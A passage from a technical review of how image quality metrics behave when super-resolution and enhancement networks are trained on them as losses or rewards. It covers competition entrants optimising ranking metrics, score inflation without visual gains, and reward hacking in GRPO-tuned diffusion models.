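where $M_B$ is the average score before the extra training, $M_T$ the average after it, and $s$ is 1 if higher scores are better and −1 if lower ones are. Most metrics improved when they served as the loss, and HyperIQA improved by 83%. Meanwhile LPIPS and PieAPP, another learned full-reference metric, got worse by up to 111%. An LPIPS value that went from 0.10 to 0.21 would be 110% worse, for instance. These percentages depend on each metric's scale, so 83% on one and 111% on another are not comparable amounts of quality. The results were nearly identical across the three models and three datasets, so the opposite movements are unlikely to be a quirk of one network.

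The table lists the artefacts that the paper describes, mainly from example frames produced by BasicVSR++.

| Metric in the loss | Weight | Artefacts | With LPIPS added to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBCNN | 0.005 | coloured dots | diminished |
| NIMA | 0.005 | coloured dots | still there |
| MDTVSFA | 0.005 | coloured dots | diminished |
| MANIQA | 0.005 | coloured dots, green dotted edges, eye-like shapes | diminished |
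| HyperIQA | 0.005 | blur | diminished |
| PaQ-2-PiQ | 0.00005 | none | none |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.005 | none | none, unless NIMA was also in the loss |

Learned metrics tend to give sharper images higher scores, so it is surprising that training on HyperIQA, the metric whose score rose the most, produced softer images. Evidently, how a metric scores ordinary images is a poor guide to what training on it will produce.

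Kashkarov and colleagues suggest that PaQ-2-PiQ caused no artefacts because its weight was so small, but this is doubtful because the metrics use different scales. PaQ-2-PiQ scores run up to about 100 and MANIQA scores up to about 1, so PaQ-2-PiQ may have influenced the training about as much as MANIQA even with a weight 100 times smaller. By the same reasoning, NIMA, whose scores run from 1 to 10, may have had several times more influence than MANIQA at the same nominal weight, which might be why its dots remained when the others faded.

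PSNR and SSIM barely changed as a result. For PSNR, the arithmetic above shows the reason, which is that faint dots add little to a squared error that is already large. A developer who watched only the training metric and PSNR would have seen a large gain in the first and almost no drop in the second. LPIPS was much better at revealing the problem. When LPIPS was not itself in the loss and it worsened sharply, that indicated artificial patterns.

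Adding LPIPS to the loss stopped the damage to both LPIPS and PieAPP. The PieAPP result is more convincing, because PieAPP was a held-out metric in those runs. Even so, the team concluded that using no-reference metrics as losses is "not fully justified", because the artefacts cancel out the gain in scores. They left a viewer study for future work, so the paper shows that artefacts appear but does not measure how much they bother people watching at normal size and speed.

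### Gains that viewers confirmed

The best case for metric losses comes from Zhang, Rangrej and colleagues at Samsung's AI Center in Toronto, who trained two networks to raise the MUSIQ scores of their output. Plain tuning left structured noise in the images, including stripes in skies and alternating blue and red pixels on a dark rock.

They removed much of it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a layer's weight matrix $W$ and trains only a small correction to it:

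$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million weights. With a rank of 48, $B$ has 48 columns and $A$ has 48 rows, so the correction has only 96,000 adjustable numbers. The network can still shift its general style, but it is less able to build intricate patterns. The correction was trained for 20,000 steps, after 300,000 steps of normal training.

The table shows scores on 100 held-out images before and after this extra training. LPIPS-ST is a version of LPIPS that tolerates small shifts in position.

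| Measure | Better | SwinIR before | SwinIR after | Real-ESRGAN before | Real-ESRGAN after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSIQ (in the loss) | higher | 66.39 | 69.70 | 65.93 | 72.69 |
| NIMA | higher | 5.16 | 5.26 | 5.25 | 5.37 |
| Q-Align | higher | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.47 | 3.69 |
| TOPIQ | higher | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| PSNR (dB) | higher | 22.30 | 22.01 | 21.54 | 21.09 |
| LPIPS | lower | 0.169 | 0.169 | 0.233 | 0.235 |
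| LPIPS-ST | lower | 0.129 | 0.123 | 0.192 | 0.179 |
| DISTS | lower | 0.123 | 0.124 | 0.158 | 0.163 |

These results look very different from those of Kashkarov and colleagues. Three no-reference metrics that were not in the loss also improved, and LPIPS barely changed. The team chose NIMA and Q-Align as checks because, of the metrics compared, they did best on image pairs that MUSIQ got wrong. The two are not fully independent, since learned metrics share some biases, such as the one towards sharpness.

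Twelve volunteers then compared images from the best SwinIR version with images from a baseline, using a slider to switch between the two. On average they preferred the SwinIR version 69.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 60.2% to 79.1%). The whole interval is above 50%, so the preference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the new version differed from the baseline in its training targets as well as the MUSIQ loss. For every training patch, the team took the original and four enhanced versions and used the one with the highest MUSIQ score as the target. Choosing among finished images cannot create new adversarial patterns, so it is a safer use of a metric than following its gradient. The new targets raised MUSIQ from 66.39 to 68.08, which was more than a third of the total rise to 70.81. The study doesn't show how much of the viewers' preference was due to the loss.

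Results on RealSR, a set of photographs from two cameras, are less reassuring. For Real-ESRGAN with the new targets, adding the MUSIQ loss raised MUSIQ from 54.73 to 65.12 but worsened LPIPS from 0.28 to 0.32 and DISTS from 0.17 to 0.19. Nobody collected ratings of these images, so the ten-point gain may partly reflect better pictures or may be mostly inflation. Zhang, Rangrej and colleagues say that a higher score does not guarantee a better picture, and they show outputs with mangled text and lines running in the wrong direction, though the baseline has similar faults.

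The choice of metric also seems to matter. When the team trained SwinIR on PaQ-2-PiQ instead, MUSIQ rose only to 67.29, but LPIPS, DISTS and SSIM all improved slightly and PSNR stayed almost the same. PaQ-2-PiQ was also one of the two metrics that left no artefacts in the video experiments. There are only two studies, but in both of them PaQ-2-PiQ was a fairly harmless loss that changed little.

Other teams report gains from training on metrics that do use the original, and Su and colleagues report gains with one they developed themselves. Such a loss can still help one network and hurt another. In *Perceptual Quality Optimization of Image Super-Resolution*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) added a loss based on their own metric to two networks. The metric's score rose for both, but viewers' average rating rose from 2.83 to 3.00 for one and fell from 2.42 to 1.92 for the other.

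### Noise, low light and underwater photographs

There is less evidence from other kinds of enhancement. Kashkarov and colleagues tested only super-resolution, though they expect their conclusions to hold elsewhere and point out that BasicVSR++ also works for denoising and deblurring. Researchers rank low-light enhancement methods by NIQE, so developers of those methods have a similar incentive to train on it.

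Underwater photography has the strongest reason to use no-reference metrics, because nobody can photograph the same reef without the water. The two most common metrics are simple weighted sums. *MetaUE* (2023), which presents an underwater enhancement network, gives them as

$$\text{UCIQE} = a_1\,\sigma_c + a_2\,\text{con}_l + a_3\,\mu_s$$

$$\text{UIQM} = c_1\,\text{UICM} + c_2\,\text{UISM} + c_3\,\text{UIConM}$$

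UIQM adds up measures of colourfulness, sharpness and contrast. In UCIQE, $\sigma_c$ is the spread of colour strength across the image, $\text{con}_l$ is the contrast in brightness and $\mu_s$ is the average saturation. The UCIQE formula does not penalise colours for being too strong, so a network can raise the score by exaggerating colour and contrast everywhere. Unlike the faint dots, this failure is visible to anyone. Restricting the network with LoRA would probably not prevent it, because a global colour change needs very little freedom.

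*Real-world Underwater Enhancement* (2019) describes a method whose excessive enhancement turned images severely red and raised their UIQM scores. Another method it describes got high UCIQE scores for images with unnatural contrast. *An Underwater Image Enhancement Benchmark Dataset and Beyond* (2019) found that viewers comparing pairs of images did not choose the methods with the best UCIQE and UIQM scores.

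For *Do Underwater Image Quality Metrics Agree with Human Perception?*, Singh, Rajput and Vishwakarma (2026) showed 20 people raw underwater photographs next to edited copies and collected 1,920 choices. Most people rejected seven of the twelve edits. For those seven, UCIQE scored the edited copy higher in 91% of pairs, and UIQM did so in 41%. The harshest edit was a filter, applied 20 times, that boosts saturation, sharpens, and raises contrast region by region. It received 1% of the votes, but UCIQE scored it above the raw photograph every time. Strong noise received 9% of the votes and also beat the raw photograph on UCIQE every time, which suggests that such a metric is a poor training target for a denoiser.

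They also applied a single, moderate pass of the filter to raw photographs from three rated datasets. In 60%, 86% and 95% of scenes, the filtered photograph had a higher UCIQE score than the enhancement people had rated best. Some of the filtered photographs may actually look better, since nobody compared them with the best enhancements directly. With UIQM, the filtered photograph scored higher in only 10% to 21% of scenes. No network was trained in these tests, but one could easily learn to apply such a filter, and a loss based on UCIQE would reward it for doing so.

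A metric that learns from underwater images might be expected to do better. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Underwater Ranker*, built one called URanker. Eleven volunteers sorted ten versions of each of 890 underwater scenes from best to worst, and URanker learned to reproduce the order. The team then used it to train an enhancement network, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{content}}(x, I) + \lambda\,\text{sigmoid}\big(-\text{URanker}(x)\big)$$

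No clean original exists, so the reference $I$ is the version that people picked as the best of several enhancements. Guo and colleagues report that a simple network trained with this extra term performed very well. They measured its performance by PSNR and SSIM against the references, which is a fairer test than URanker's own score.

The sigmoid also weakens the push toward a higher score as the score rises, because its slope flattens. At a URanker score of 4, the push is only a fourteenth of what it is at 0. This probably makes little difference in practice. In the examples that Singh and colleagues print, URanker's scores go no higher than 1.7, where about half the push remains. *RankSRGAN* likewise reports similar results with and without a sigmoid.

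URanker's agreement with people also varied between datasets. Singh and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. URanker reached between 0.20 and 0.41 on four rated datasets but only 0.06 on their own edited photographs, although it had trained on enhanced versions of the same scenes. This is probably because its training images came from ordinary enhancement methods and included few deliberately overdone edits. In three printed examples, URanker gave a higher score to the photograph that had been filtered 20 times than to the enhancement people had chosen. A network trained to raise URanker's score would need the content loss to keep it from producing such images.

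*UIEDP* (2023) instead uses URanker and MUSIQ while generating each picture. It is a diffusion model that follows the gradients of both metrics, together with losses that keep the result similar to a guide image. The metrics therefore influence every picture separately, as they would in an attack on a single image, but the similarity losses limit their effect. *UIEDP* also reports its results on URanker and MUSIQ, but good scores on these metrics are weak evidence of image quality because the method raises them directly.

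## Have competition entrants trained on the metrics that rank them?

Yes, and they usually disclose it in the method descriptions they send to the organisers. In the perceptual track of a major super-resolution competition in 2026, the three best teams each trained their network with a loss that targeted at least one metric in the scoring formula. The practice seems fairly new. In 2018, when a competition first ranked entries by how realistic they looked, the organisers reviewed the entrants' losses and listed none that targeted the ranking metrics.

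### The 2018 PIRM challenge

Most earlier super-resolution competitions ranked entries by PSNR or SSIM, which favour blurry output. Blau, Mechrez and colleagues (2018), in *2018 PIRM Challenge on Perceptual Image Super-resolution*, describe a competition that ranked realism instead. Twenty-one teams enlarged 100 test images by a factor of four, and the organisers computed a perceptual index for each entry:

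$$\text{PI} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big((10 - \text{Ma}) + \text{NIQE}\big)$$

Here Ma is the score from the learned no-reference metric of Ma, Yang and colleagues, where higher is better. A lower index is better.

Neither part of the index compares an image with the original, so a team could have scored very well by submitting unrelated sharp photographs. To prevent this, the organisers set up three classes that limited the root-mean-square pixel error from the original to 11.5, 12.5 and 16 brightness levels, or about 26.9, 26.2 and 24.1 dB of PSNR. The entry with the best index in each class won.

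The organisers then compared the index with human ratings. Thirty-five raters each saw 20 images as processed by 12 methods (the top ten entries and two older networks) and rated them from 1 ("definitely fake") to 4 ("definitely real") without seeing the originals. Across the ten entries, the index had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the average ratings. Within a class, however, the index did not always give the same order as the raters.

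A correlation of 0.83 is compatible with poor rankings inside the classes. Suppose ten entries fall into classes of three, three and four, and an index puts the classes in the right order but reverses the order inside each one. The squared rank differences add up to 8 + 8 + 20 = 36, and

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 36}{10 \times 99} = 0.78$$

So an index could get every comparison within a class wrong and still look good overall, even though the prizes depended on those comparisons. The real index did better. Among the more realistic entries, it and NIQE still followed the ratings, while LPIPS, BRISQUE and Ma's metric did not.

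The losses that Blau and colleagues list are mostly adversarial losses and feature comparisons, with some based on texture, edges or MS-SSIM, and they include neither NIQE nor Ma's metric. Each team could submit up to ten final entries, so it could still have used the index to choose between versions of its network. But the 0.83 comes from networks that, as far as the organisers' account shows, were not trained on the index. It is therefore weak evidence about how the index would rank networks trained to lower it, such as RankSRGAN, which was trained on an imitation of NIQE a year later.

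### The NTIRE scoring formula

NTIRE (New Trends in Image Restoration and Enhancement) is an annual workshop that runs many image-processing competitions. Its main super-resolution challenge also uses a factor of four, and in 2025 and 2026 it had two tracks. The restoration track ranked entries by PSNR. The perceptual track ranked them by

$$\text{Score} = (1-\text{LPIPS}) + (1-\text{DISTS}) + \text{CLIP-IQA} + \text{MANIQA} + \frac{\text{MUSIQ}}{100} + \max\!\left(0, \frac{10-\text{NIQE}}{10}\right)$$

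Each of the six terms normally lies between 0 and 1, and the formula gives them equal weight. Only the first two compare the output with the original.

In practice the weights are far from equal, because entries differ much more on some metrics than on others. *The Fourth Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4) at NTIRE 2026* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists all 31 of that year's entries. Across them, the CLIP-IQA term varied by 0.58 points, the NIQE, MUSIQ and MANIQA terms by about 0.4 to 0.5 each, LPIPS by 0.24, and DISTS by only 0.12. A team seeking a higher place therefore had most to gain from the metrics that don't use the original image. The entry AIT was far worse than I2WM&JNU on both LPIPS (0.387 against 0.169) and DISTS (0.180 against 0.093), yet finished one place above it with a score 0.32 points higher.

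A perfect reconstruction might not have won. It would get the full two points for LPIPS and DISTS, but its other four terms would depend on how the metrics score the original photographs, which the organisers did not publish. If they scored the same on CLIP-IQA, MANIQA, MUSIQ and NIQE as OmniVR's clean video clips, a perfect reconstruction would get

$$2 + 0.558 + 0.477 + 0.675 + 0.597 \approx 4.31$$

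and four entries in 2026 scored higher than that. The competition used different images, so the true figure could easily be a few tenths higher or lower. The originals' own score would be a useful extra row in the results table.

Entrants also had the means to optimise the score. The organisers published the scoring script and the metrics' trained weights, so a team could compute the gradients of the learned metrics used to score its images. During development, the competition server returned all the metric values as soon as a team uploaded its images.

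### Which teams used metric losses

SNUCV, a team from Seoul National University, won the perceptual track of the 2025 competition, which had 25 valid entries. *NTIRE 2025 Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team trained its model on LPIPS and on a loss that uses CLIP to compare the output with the phrases "Good photo" and "Bad photo". The second loss is essentially CLIP-IQA, so SNUCV trained on two of the six metrics used to rank the track.

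In 2026 the leading teams went further. The table shows the top three teams in the perceptual track and, for comparison, two that did well in the restoration track without adding metric losses.

| Team | Ranking metrics in the loss | LPIPS | CLIP-IQA | NIQE | Perceptual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamsungAICamera | all six | 0.149 | 0.966 | 3.62 | 4.79 |
| VEPG | all except NIQE | 0.172 | 0.949 | 2.92 | 4.77 |
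| HONORAICamera | a CLIP loss aimed at CLIP-IQA | 0.202 | 0.887 | 3.26 | 4.48 |
| I2WM&JNU | none (no new training) | 0.169 | 0.493 | 4.41 | 3.77 |
| IK-Lab | none | 0.231 | 0.498 | 5.43 | 3.55 |

The SamsungAICamera team first trained its network on pixel errors and a wavelet loss, which compares images at several levels of detail. It then added all six ranking metrics to the loss to improve perceptual quality and match the challenge's criteria. The metrics have different scales, so the team used a grid search to choose their weights. NIQE made training unstable, so the team replaced it with an approximation that has usable gradients.

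VEPG adapted an image generator with 4 billion parameters, training it partly on the competition's formula with different weights and without the NIQE term. For MUSIQ, CLIP-IQA and MANIQA, it rescaled each score $s$ to run from 0 to 1 and minimised $1-s$, with weights of 0.8, 1 and 0.8. It also minimised LPIPS with a weight of 5 and DISTS with a weight of 1. Three further losses, including pixel error and an adversarial loss, kept the output realistic and close to the original. VEPG had the second-best NIQE in the field without training on it, so its gains were not limited to the metrics in its loss. However, NIQE agrees poorly with viewers on modern outputs, so this is only modest evidence that the pictures looked better.

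The HONORAICamera team added a CLIP loss specifically to raise its CLIP-IQA score in the challenge. It reported that the loss may add false textures and high-frequency artefacts, and that images for practical use look more natural without it. Chen and colleagues give no measurements for the version without the loss, but the team had little reason to invent a flaw in its own entry.

Entrants had a strong incentive to train on the metrics. HONORAICamera finished 0.087 points ahead of fourth place, and NTIRE (2026) offers certificates to the top three in each track. If dropping the loss had lowered its CLIP-IQA score by more than 0.087, with everything else unchanged, the team would have lost its certificate by submitting the pictures it thought looked better. IK-Lab, which finished fourth on restoration and 23rd on perception, attributed its weak perceptual result partly to not using metric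 losses.

### One team's scores in two consecutive years

SamsungAICamera entered in both years. In 2025 it trained only on pixel errors and a wavelet loss, and its perceptual score was 3.7692. In 2026 it included all six metrics in the loss and scored 4.7853, a rise of 1.0161. Its CLIP-IQA score increased from 0.4934 to 0.9660, which accounts for nearly half of that rise. The four no-reference metrics together account for about 95% of it.

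In terms of CLIP-IQA's two prompts, the balance between "Good photo." and "Bad photo." went from about even to 28 to 1.

The scoring probably did not change between the years, since another team, ACVLAB, has identical results in both tables. The 2026 table also seems to include something very close to Samsung's 2025 network. The team I2WM&JNU did no training and blended the outputs of two published networks, one of which is labelled SRC-B, the abbreviation for Samsung's research institute in Beijing. The blend scored 3.7671, only 0.0021 below Samsung's 2025 result, so the networks can be compared term by term within one year's table.

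| Term | I2WM&JNU | SamsungAICamera | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.1688 | 0.1493 | 0.020 |
| DISTS | 0.0931 | 0.0648 | 0.028 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.4930 | 0.9660 | 0.473 |
| MANIQA | 0.3565 | 0.6320 | 0.276 |
| MUSIQ | 62.07 | 76.29 | 0.142 |
| NIQE | 4.413 | 3.616 | 0.080 |

The two terms that compare the output with the original image account for less than 5% of the difference. Score inflation would produce a lopsided gain like this, but several other things could also explain it.

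Samsung's system had changed in other ways. The new version feeds features from its first stage into its second, and the team trained it on 2 million of its own images as well as public data. The team also replaced a loss that favours blur with one that favours detail, and almost any such change raises no-reference scores. In the supplement to the 2025 report, Chen and colleagues describe Aimanga, an unranked entry with an ordinary adversarial network and no stated metric loss. It scored 4.1781, 0.41 more than Samsung's 2025 entry. So perhaps 40% of Samsung's later rise could have been achieved without a metric loss, though Aimanga's team used NIQE, MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA to evaluate its network and may have tuned it to them.

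It is also unclear whether Samsung's 2026 figures all describe the same images. The PSNR column is labelled "Track 1", and a team could have submitted different images to each track. Samsung had the highest PSNR, at 33.73 dB, while the next eight teams in the perceptual ranking had between 21.8 and 25.7 dB. If one set of images produced every figure, the no-reference scores rose greatly with no loss of pixel accuracy, which would suggest that the changes were very faint. Shifting every pixel by one brightness level would have lowered Samsung's PSNR by only about 0.15 dB, and a pattern purely in colour would not have lowered it at all, because the organisers compute PSNR from brightness alone. If there were two sets, the images submitted for the perceptual ranking may contain a lot of visible new texture, and viewers may well have liked it.

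The remaining columns cannot settle the question, because all six metrics in the perceptual score were also in Samsung's loss. Chen and colleagues nevertheless credit the winner with "successfully balancing both objective metrics and subjective quality", although neither they nor the main report on the 2025 competition describes a viewer study. My best guess is that Samsung's rise combines a real gain in detail with substantial inflation on CLIP-IQA and MANIQA, but only viewer ratings of the images could show how much each contributed.

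### Did the teams break any rules?

The fairness rules of the 2026 challenge forbid training on the test originals and allow declared outside datasets and pre-trained models, but they do not mention metric losses. The rules of a sister competition for phones explicitly allow no-reference metrics in training and testing, which is "considered a fair practice" according to *The First Challenge on Mobile Real-World Image Super-Resolution at NTIRE 2026* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

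The phone competition used the same perceptual formula but also rewarded speed:

$$\text{Final score} = 2^{\text{Score}} \times \text{Speedup}^{0.2}$$

One extra point on the perceptual score doubles the final score, while a network would have to run 32 times faster to double it through speed. Five of the six teams whose methods the main report describes trained on ranking metrics. The sixth, YuFans, applied strong sharpening, local contrast enhancement and a 20% boost in saturation after the network ran, and reported gains on CLIP-IQA and MUSIQ. But its official scores on both ranked 13th out of 16, and it placed fifth overall because of its speed.

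Two results from this competition suggest that the formula produced strange rankings. The Antman team took Real-ESRGAN, a standard adversarial network, and trained it further on pixel error and every ranking metric except NIQE. The team had the highest MANIQA score of the 16 teams but ranked 13th on NIQE. The EIC-ECNU team had by far the best LPIPS and DISTS scores but only the seventh-best perceptual score. Li and colleagues report no viewer ratings, so these results show that the metrics conflict but not which one was right.

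Training on the ranking metric is much riskier in the perceptual track than in the restoration track. Restoration teams train on pixel error and are ranked by it, so they can raise their score only by getting closer to the original photograph. The no-reference scores used in the perceptual track can also rise because of a pattern that means nothing to a viewer. Entrants can still reasonably say that they optimised a published objective, within the rules, and told everyone how. They can add that nobody complains about the same practice in the restoration track.

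So I don't think the teams did anything wrong, but their defence doesn't show that the ranking reflects visual quality, which is what most people will assume a "perceptual" ranking does. Publicity adds to the confusion. Samsung Research's *Celebrating Samsung R&D Institute China-Beijing's Outstanding Achievements at NTIRE* (2026) credits the first place to the network's architecture and leaves out the metric losses, so readers could easily conclude that the architecture produced the whole gain.

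The organisers are better placed to fix this than the teams, because a team that stops using metric losses while others keep them drops in the ranking.

### Ranking by human judgement

Some competitions have used human judgments to rank entries. *NTIRE 2020 Challenge on Perceptual Extreme Super-Resolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2020) describes one in which 19 teams enlarged images by a factor of 16 and a user study ranked the best six methods. The table shows the top three. The perceptual index comes from the PIRM challenge, and lower is better on both metrics.

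| Place in the user study | Team | Main losses | LPIPS | Perceptual index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OPPO-Research | pixel error, feature comparison, adversarial | 0.348 | 3.97 |
| 2 | CIPLAB | pixel error, LPIPS, feature matching, adversarial | 0.352 | 3.76 |
| 3 | HiImageTeam | pixel error, feature comparison, adversarial | 0.368 | 4.38 |

CIPLAB trained on LPIPS instead of the usual feature comparison, which had produced noise and imprecise detail at such a large magnification. It would have won on the perceptual index, but it came second both with viewers and on LPIPS. Training on the metric therefore doesn't appear to have distorted its ranking. This is only one entry, and LPIPS compares the output with the original, so the result is little evidence about losses such as CLIP-IQA, which score the output alone.

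The 2020 entrants also had less opportunity to tune their networks to the judges. During development, the server returned only PSNR and SSIM, which the organisers used just to check that uploads had worked. Teams could still train on any metric, but without knowing whether viewers would like the result.

Human ranking also has weaknesses. The user study ranked only six of the 19 methods, so the choice of those six also mattered. Raters who don't see the original, like those at PIRM, cannot penalise convincing detail that was never in the scene. PIRM's limits on pixel error help with this, but they do little against faint patterns. One PIRM entry had an error of 11.44 under a limit of 11.5, and adding an unrelated pattern that changed every pixel by one brightness level would have raised the error only to 11.48.

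A viewer study the size of PIRM's would have been enough to test whether viewers also preferred the 2026 winners. PIRM's study covered its ten top entries and two older networks, with 8,400 ratings from 35 people. Even rating all 100 test images from all 31 entries of 2026, with 13 ratings per image as in DISRQAD, would take about 40,000 judgments.

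## What happens when a quality metric is the reward in reinforcement learning?

When a quality metric is the reward, the score can rise while the pictures get worse, as can happen when the metric is the loss. Reinforcement learning doesn't need the metric's gradient, so developers can use anything that returns a number, including a large language model that accepts images. Recent work on super-resolution has mostly looked for rewards that are harder to exploit, usually by adding information that a single no-reference score leaves out.

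### How a score becomes a training signal

A diffusion network starts from random noise, so it can restore the same small image in many slightly different ways. Group-relative training (GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation) makes use of this. The network produces a group of $G$ restorations of one image, the metric gives them scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the training program turns each score into an advantage:

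$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training then makes restorations with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the metric scores sharper images higher and gives four restorations the scores below, which have a mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.084.

| Restoration | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly blurred | 0.50 | −0.96 |
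| Faithful, a little noisy | 0.54 | −0.48 |
| Faithful and clean | 0.56 | −0.24 |
| Over-sharpened, with halos | 0.72 | +1.67 |

Only the over-sharpened picture has a positive advantage. Training makes even the faithful, clean one less likely.

Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges small differences. Scores of 0.5792, 0.5796, 0.5798 and 0.5814 would give the same four advantages. Restorations of one image by one network are often about equally good, and the metric's errors then determine which ones training reinforces.

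To limit the size of each update, the program compares how likely a restoration is under the new weights and under the old ones. If $\rho_i$ is that ratio, training maximises the group's total of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

which removes the incentive to push $\rho_i$ further than $\epsilon$ from 1 in the favoured direction. Many versions also penalise the network for drifting away from its starting point. With a raw score $r(x)$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal end point is

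$$p(x) \propto p_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting network's distribution over outputs. Suppose 1% of its outputs are over-sharpened, and these score 0.16 higher than the rest. With $\beta = 0.1$ their share grows to about 5%, and with $\beta = 0.03$ to 68%. GRPO normalises the scores, so it follows this formula only roughly, but the formula shows that the penalty slows exploitation without removing the reason for it.

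A metric used as a loss shows the network which way to change every pixel value, while a reward is only one number per picture. In the earlier worked example, random changes of one brightness level moved the score by about 0.0002, compared with 0.15 for changes chosen using the gradient. Sampling is therefore unlikely to find such a faint pattern. Edge strength and texture vary much more between samples, so the network probably learns to exploit stronger edges and busier textures first.

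That fits the description of reward hacking (gaining a high reward by a route the designer didn't intend) in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), a survey of image, video and sound generators. The survey describes scores that keep rising late in training while artefacts appear, colours become oversaturated and styles grow monotonous. It also discusses a cause specific to this kind of training. Many generators are deterministic once the initial noise is fixed, so developers add more randomness during sampling to get varied groups of outputs. This can leave grain in the picture, which a reward model may score as fine texture.

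### A reward that locates flaws

*FinPercep-RM* (Liu, Fan et al., 2025) attributes reward hacking in super-resolution to metrics that give only one global score. If such a metric worked like an average over the image, a drop in quality from 0.7 to 0.2 in a patch covering 2% of the area would lower the score by only 0.01. A little extra sharpness everywhere could easily raise it by more than that. In one of the paper's examples, CLIP-IQA and MANIQA gave a subtly distorted image nearly the same score as the original, while people rated it clearly lower.

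They tuned three diffusion networks with CLIP-IQA as the reward and tested each on four sets of real photographs. In all 12 combinations, CLIP-IQA rose while MUSIQ, MANIQA and LIQE (another no-reference metric based on CLIP) fell. LPIPS got worse in all six combinations where originals were available.

The main experiments used ReFL (reward feedback learning), which feeds the reward's gradient back into the network, so they are close to training on a metric loss. But the team also tuned one network, DiT4SR, with GRPO and with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. The table gives results on the RealLQ250 photographs. Higher is better on all three metrics.

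| Reward | Training method | CLIP-IQA | MANIQA | LIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.578 | 0.632 | 4.36 |
| CLIP-IQA | ReFL | 0.583 | 0.615 | 4.23 |
| CLIP-IQA | DPO | 0.591 | 0.608 | 4.12 |
| CLIP-IQA | GRPO | 0.589 | 0.602 | 4.06 |
| FinPercep-RM | ReFL | 0.586 | 0.658 | 4.57 |
| FinPercep-RM | DPO | 0.585 | 0.651 | 4.46 |
| FinPercep-RM | GRPO | 0.584 | 0.645 | 4.39 |

With CLIP-IQA as the reward, DPO and GRPO lowered the held-out metrics slightly more than ReFL did, even though they don't use the metric's gradient.

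FinPercep-RM, the team's replacement reward, predicts where the flaws are as well as how good the picture is. Its training data, FGR-30k, consists of 30,000 images with flaws in known places. The team damaged good photographs, restored them with several diffusion networks, and pasted regions of each restoration $I_{SR}$ into the original $I$:

$$I_{\text{mix}} = M \odot I_{SR} + (1-M)\odot I$$

The mask $M$ is 1 in the pasted region and 0 elsewhere. Some masks are random shapes and others follow the outline of an object. The target map of flaws combines two differences from the original, one between pixel values and one between the features $f$ that a general-purpose image network, DINOv3, extracts:

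$$M_{\text{flaw}} = \text{normalise}\big(\alpha\,|I_{\text{mix}}-I| + (1-\alpha)(1-\cos(f_{\text{mix}}, f))\big)$$

In these maps, which no person annotated, a "flaw" is any departure from the original, including a different but equally convincing patch of grass. The reward model could also learn to detect the seams around pasted regions, which real outputs don't have.

The model has an encoder taken from CLIP-IQA and a decoder that predicts the flaw map. It multiplies the encoder's deepest features by the map before computing the score, so the score depends directly on the flaws it locates. One loss term compares the predicted map with the target. A second requires the original to score above the mixed image, and the mixed image above the full restoration. A third keeps the original's score close to the one CLIP-IQA would give it, so that scores from different stages stay comparable.

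The new reward reacts strongly to small local changes, and training a network on it from the start was unstable. The team therefore developed the reward and the restoration network together. The network first trains on plain CLIP-IQA. The team then adds a small decoder to the reward model, and later enlarges the decoder and adds trainable parts to the encoder. The network trains on each stricter version of the reward in turn.

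An ablation with DiT4SR on RealLQ250 shows what each part contributes.

| Version | MUSIQ | MANIQA |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned network | 71.83 | 0.632 |
| CLIP-IQA as the reward | 70.46 | 0.615 |
| Full FinPercep-RM method | 73.46 | 0.658 |
| Flaw maps from pixel differences only | 72.12 | 0.638 |
| Global score and flaw penalty simply added | 72.33 | 0.650 |
| No curriculum | 71.98 | 0.645 |
| Fixed model size, flaw-related losses phased in | 72.84 | 0.648 |

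The full method beats the CLIP-IQA reward by 3 points on MUSIQ, and about half of that gain comes from the curriculum. Without the curriculum, the new reward avoids the drop that CLIP-IQA causes but hardly improves on the untuned network. The ablation leaves out LPIPS and viewers' ratings, so it doesn't show directly which parts prevent artefacts. But LPIPS improved in all six combinations with the full method, which makes real improvement more likely.

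### Rewards that include the small image

Because a restored image can look flawless and still be wrong, several teams have built rewards that take the low-resolution input along with the output. Invented content can then lower the score even when there is no original image to compare against.

*RealSR-R1* (Qiao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen2.5-VL, a general language model that accepts images, as a judge. The model receives the input and three restorations at once, and rates each restoration for quality, realism and consistency with the input. Three further rewards check the format of the network's output, its estimate of the damage and its description of the scene. The team used OST-Val, a set of artificially degraded photographs, to compare this judge with rewards made of ordinary metrics. Lower is better for LPIPS, and higher is better for the other metrics.

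| Reward for the restored image | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | MANIQA | CLIP-IQA | TOPIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four full-reference metrics | 19.89 | 0.367 | 0.658 | 0.685 | 0.763 |
| Four no-reference metrics | 17.73 | 0.478 | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.817 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 18.29 | 0.412 | 0.686 | 0.713 | 0.809 |

The network trained with Qwen2.5-VL has nearly the same no-reference scores as the one rewarded for those scores, and its outputs are closer to the originals. LPIPS was 0.443 without any reward for the restored image. The no-reference reward made it worse, while training with Qwen2.5-VL improved it.

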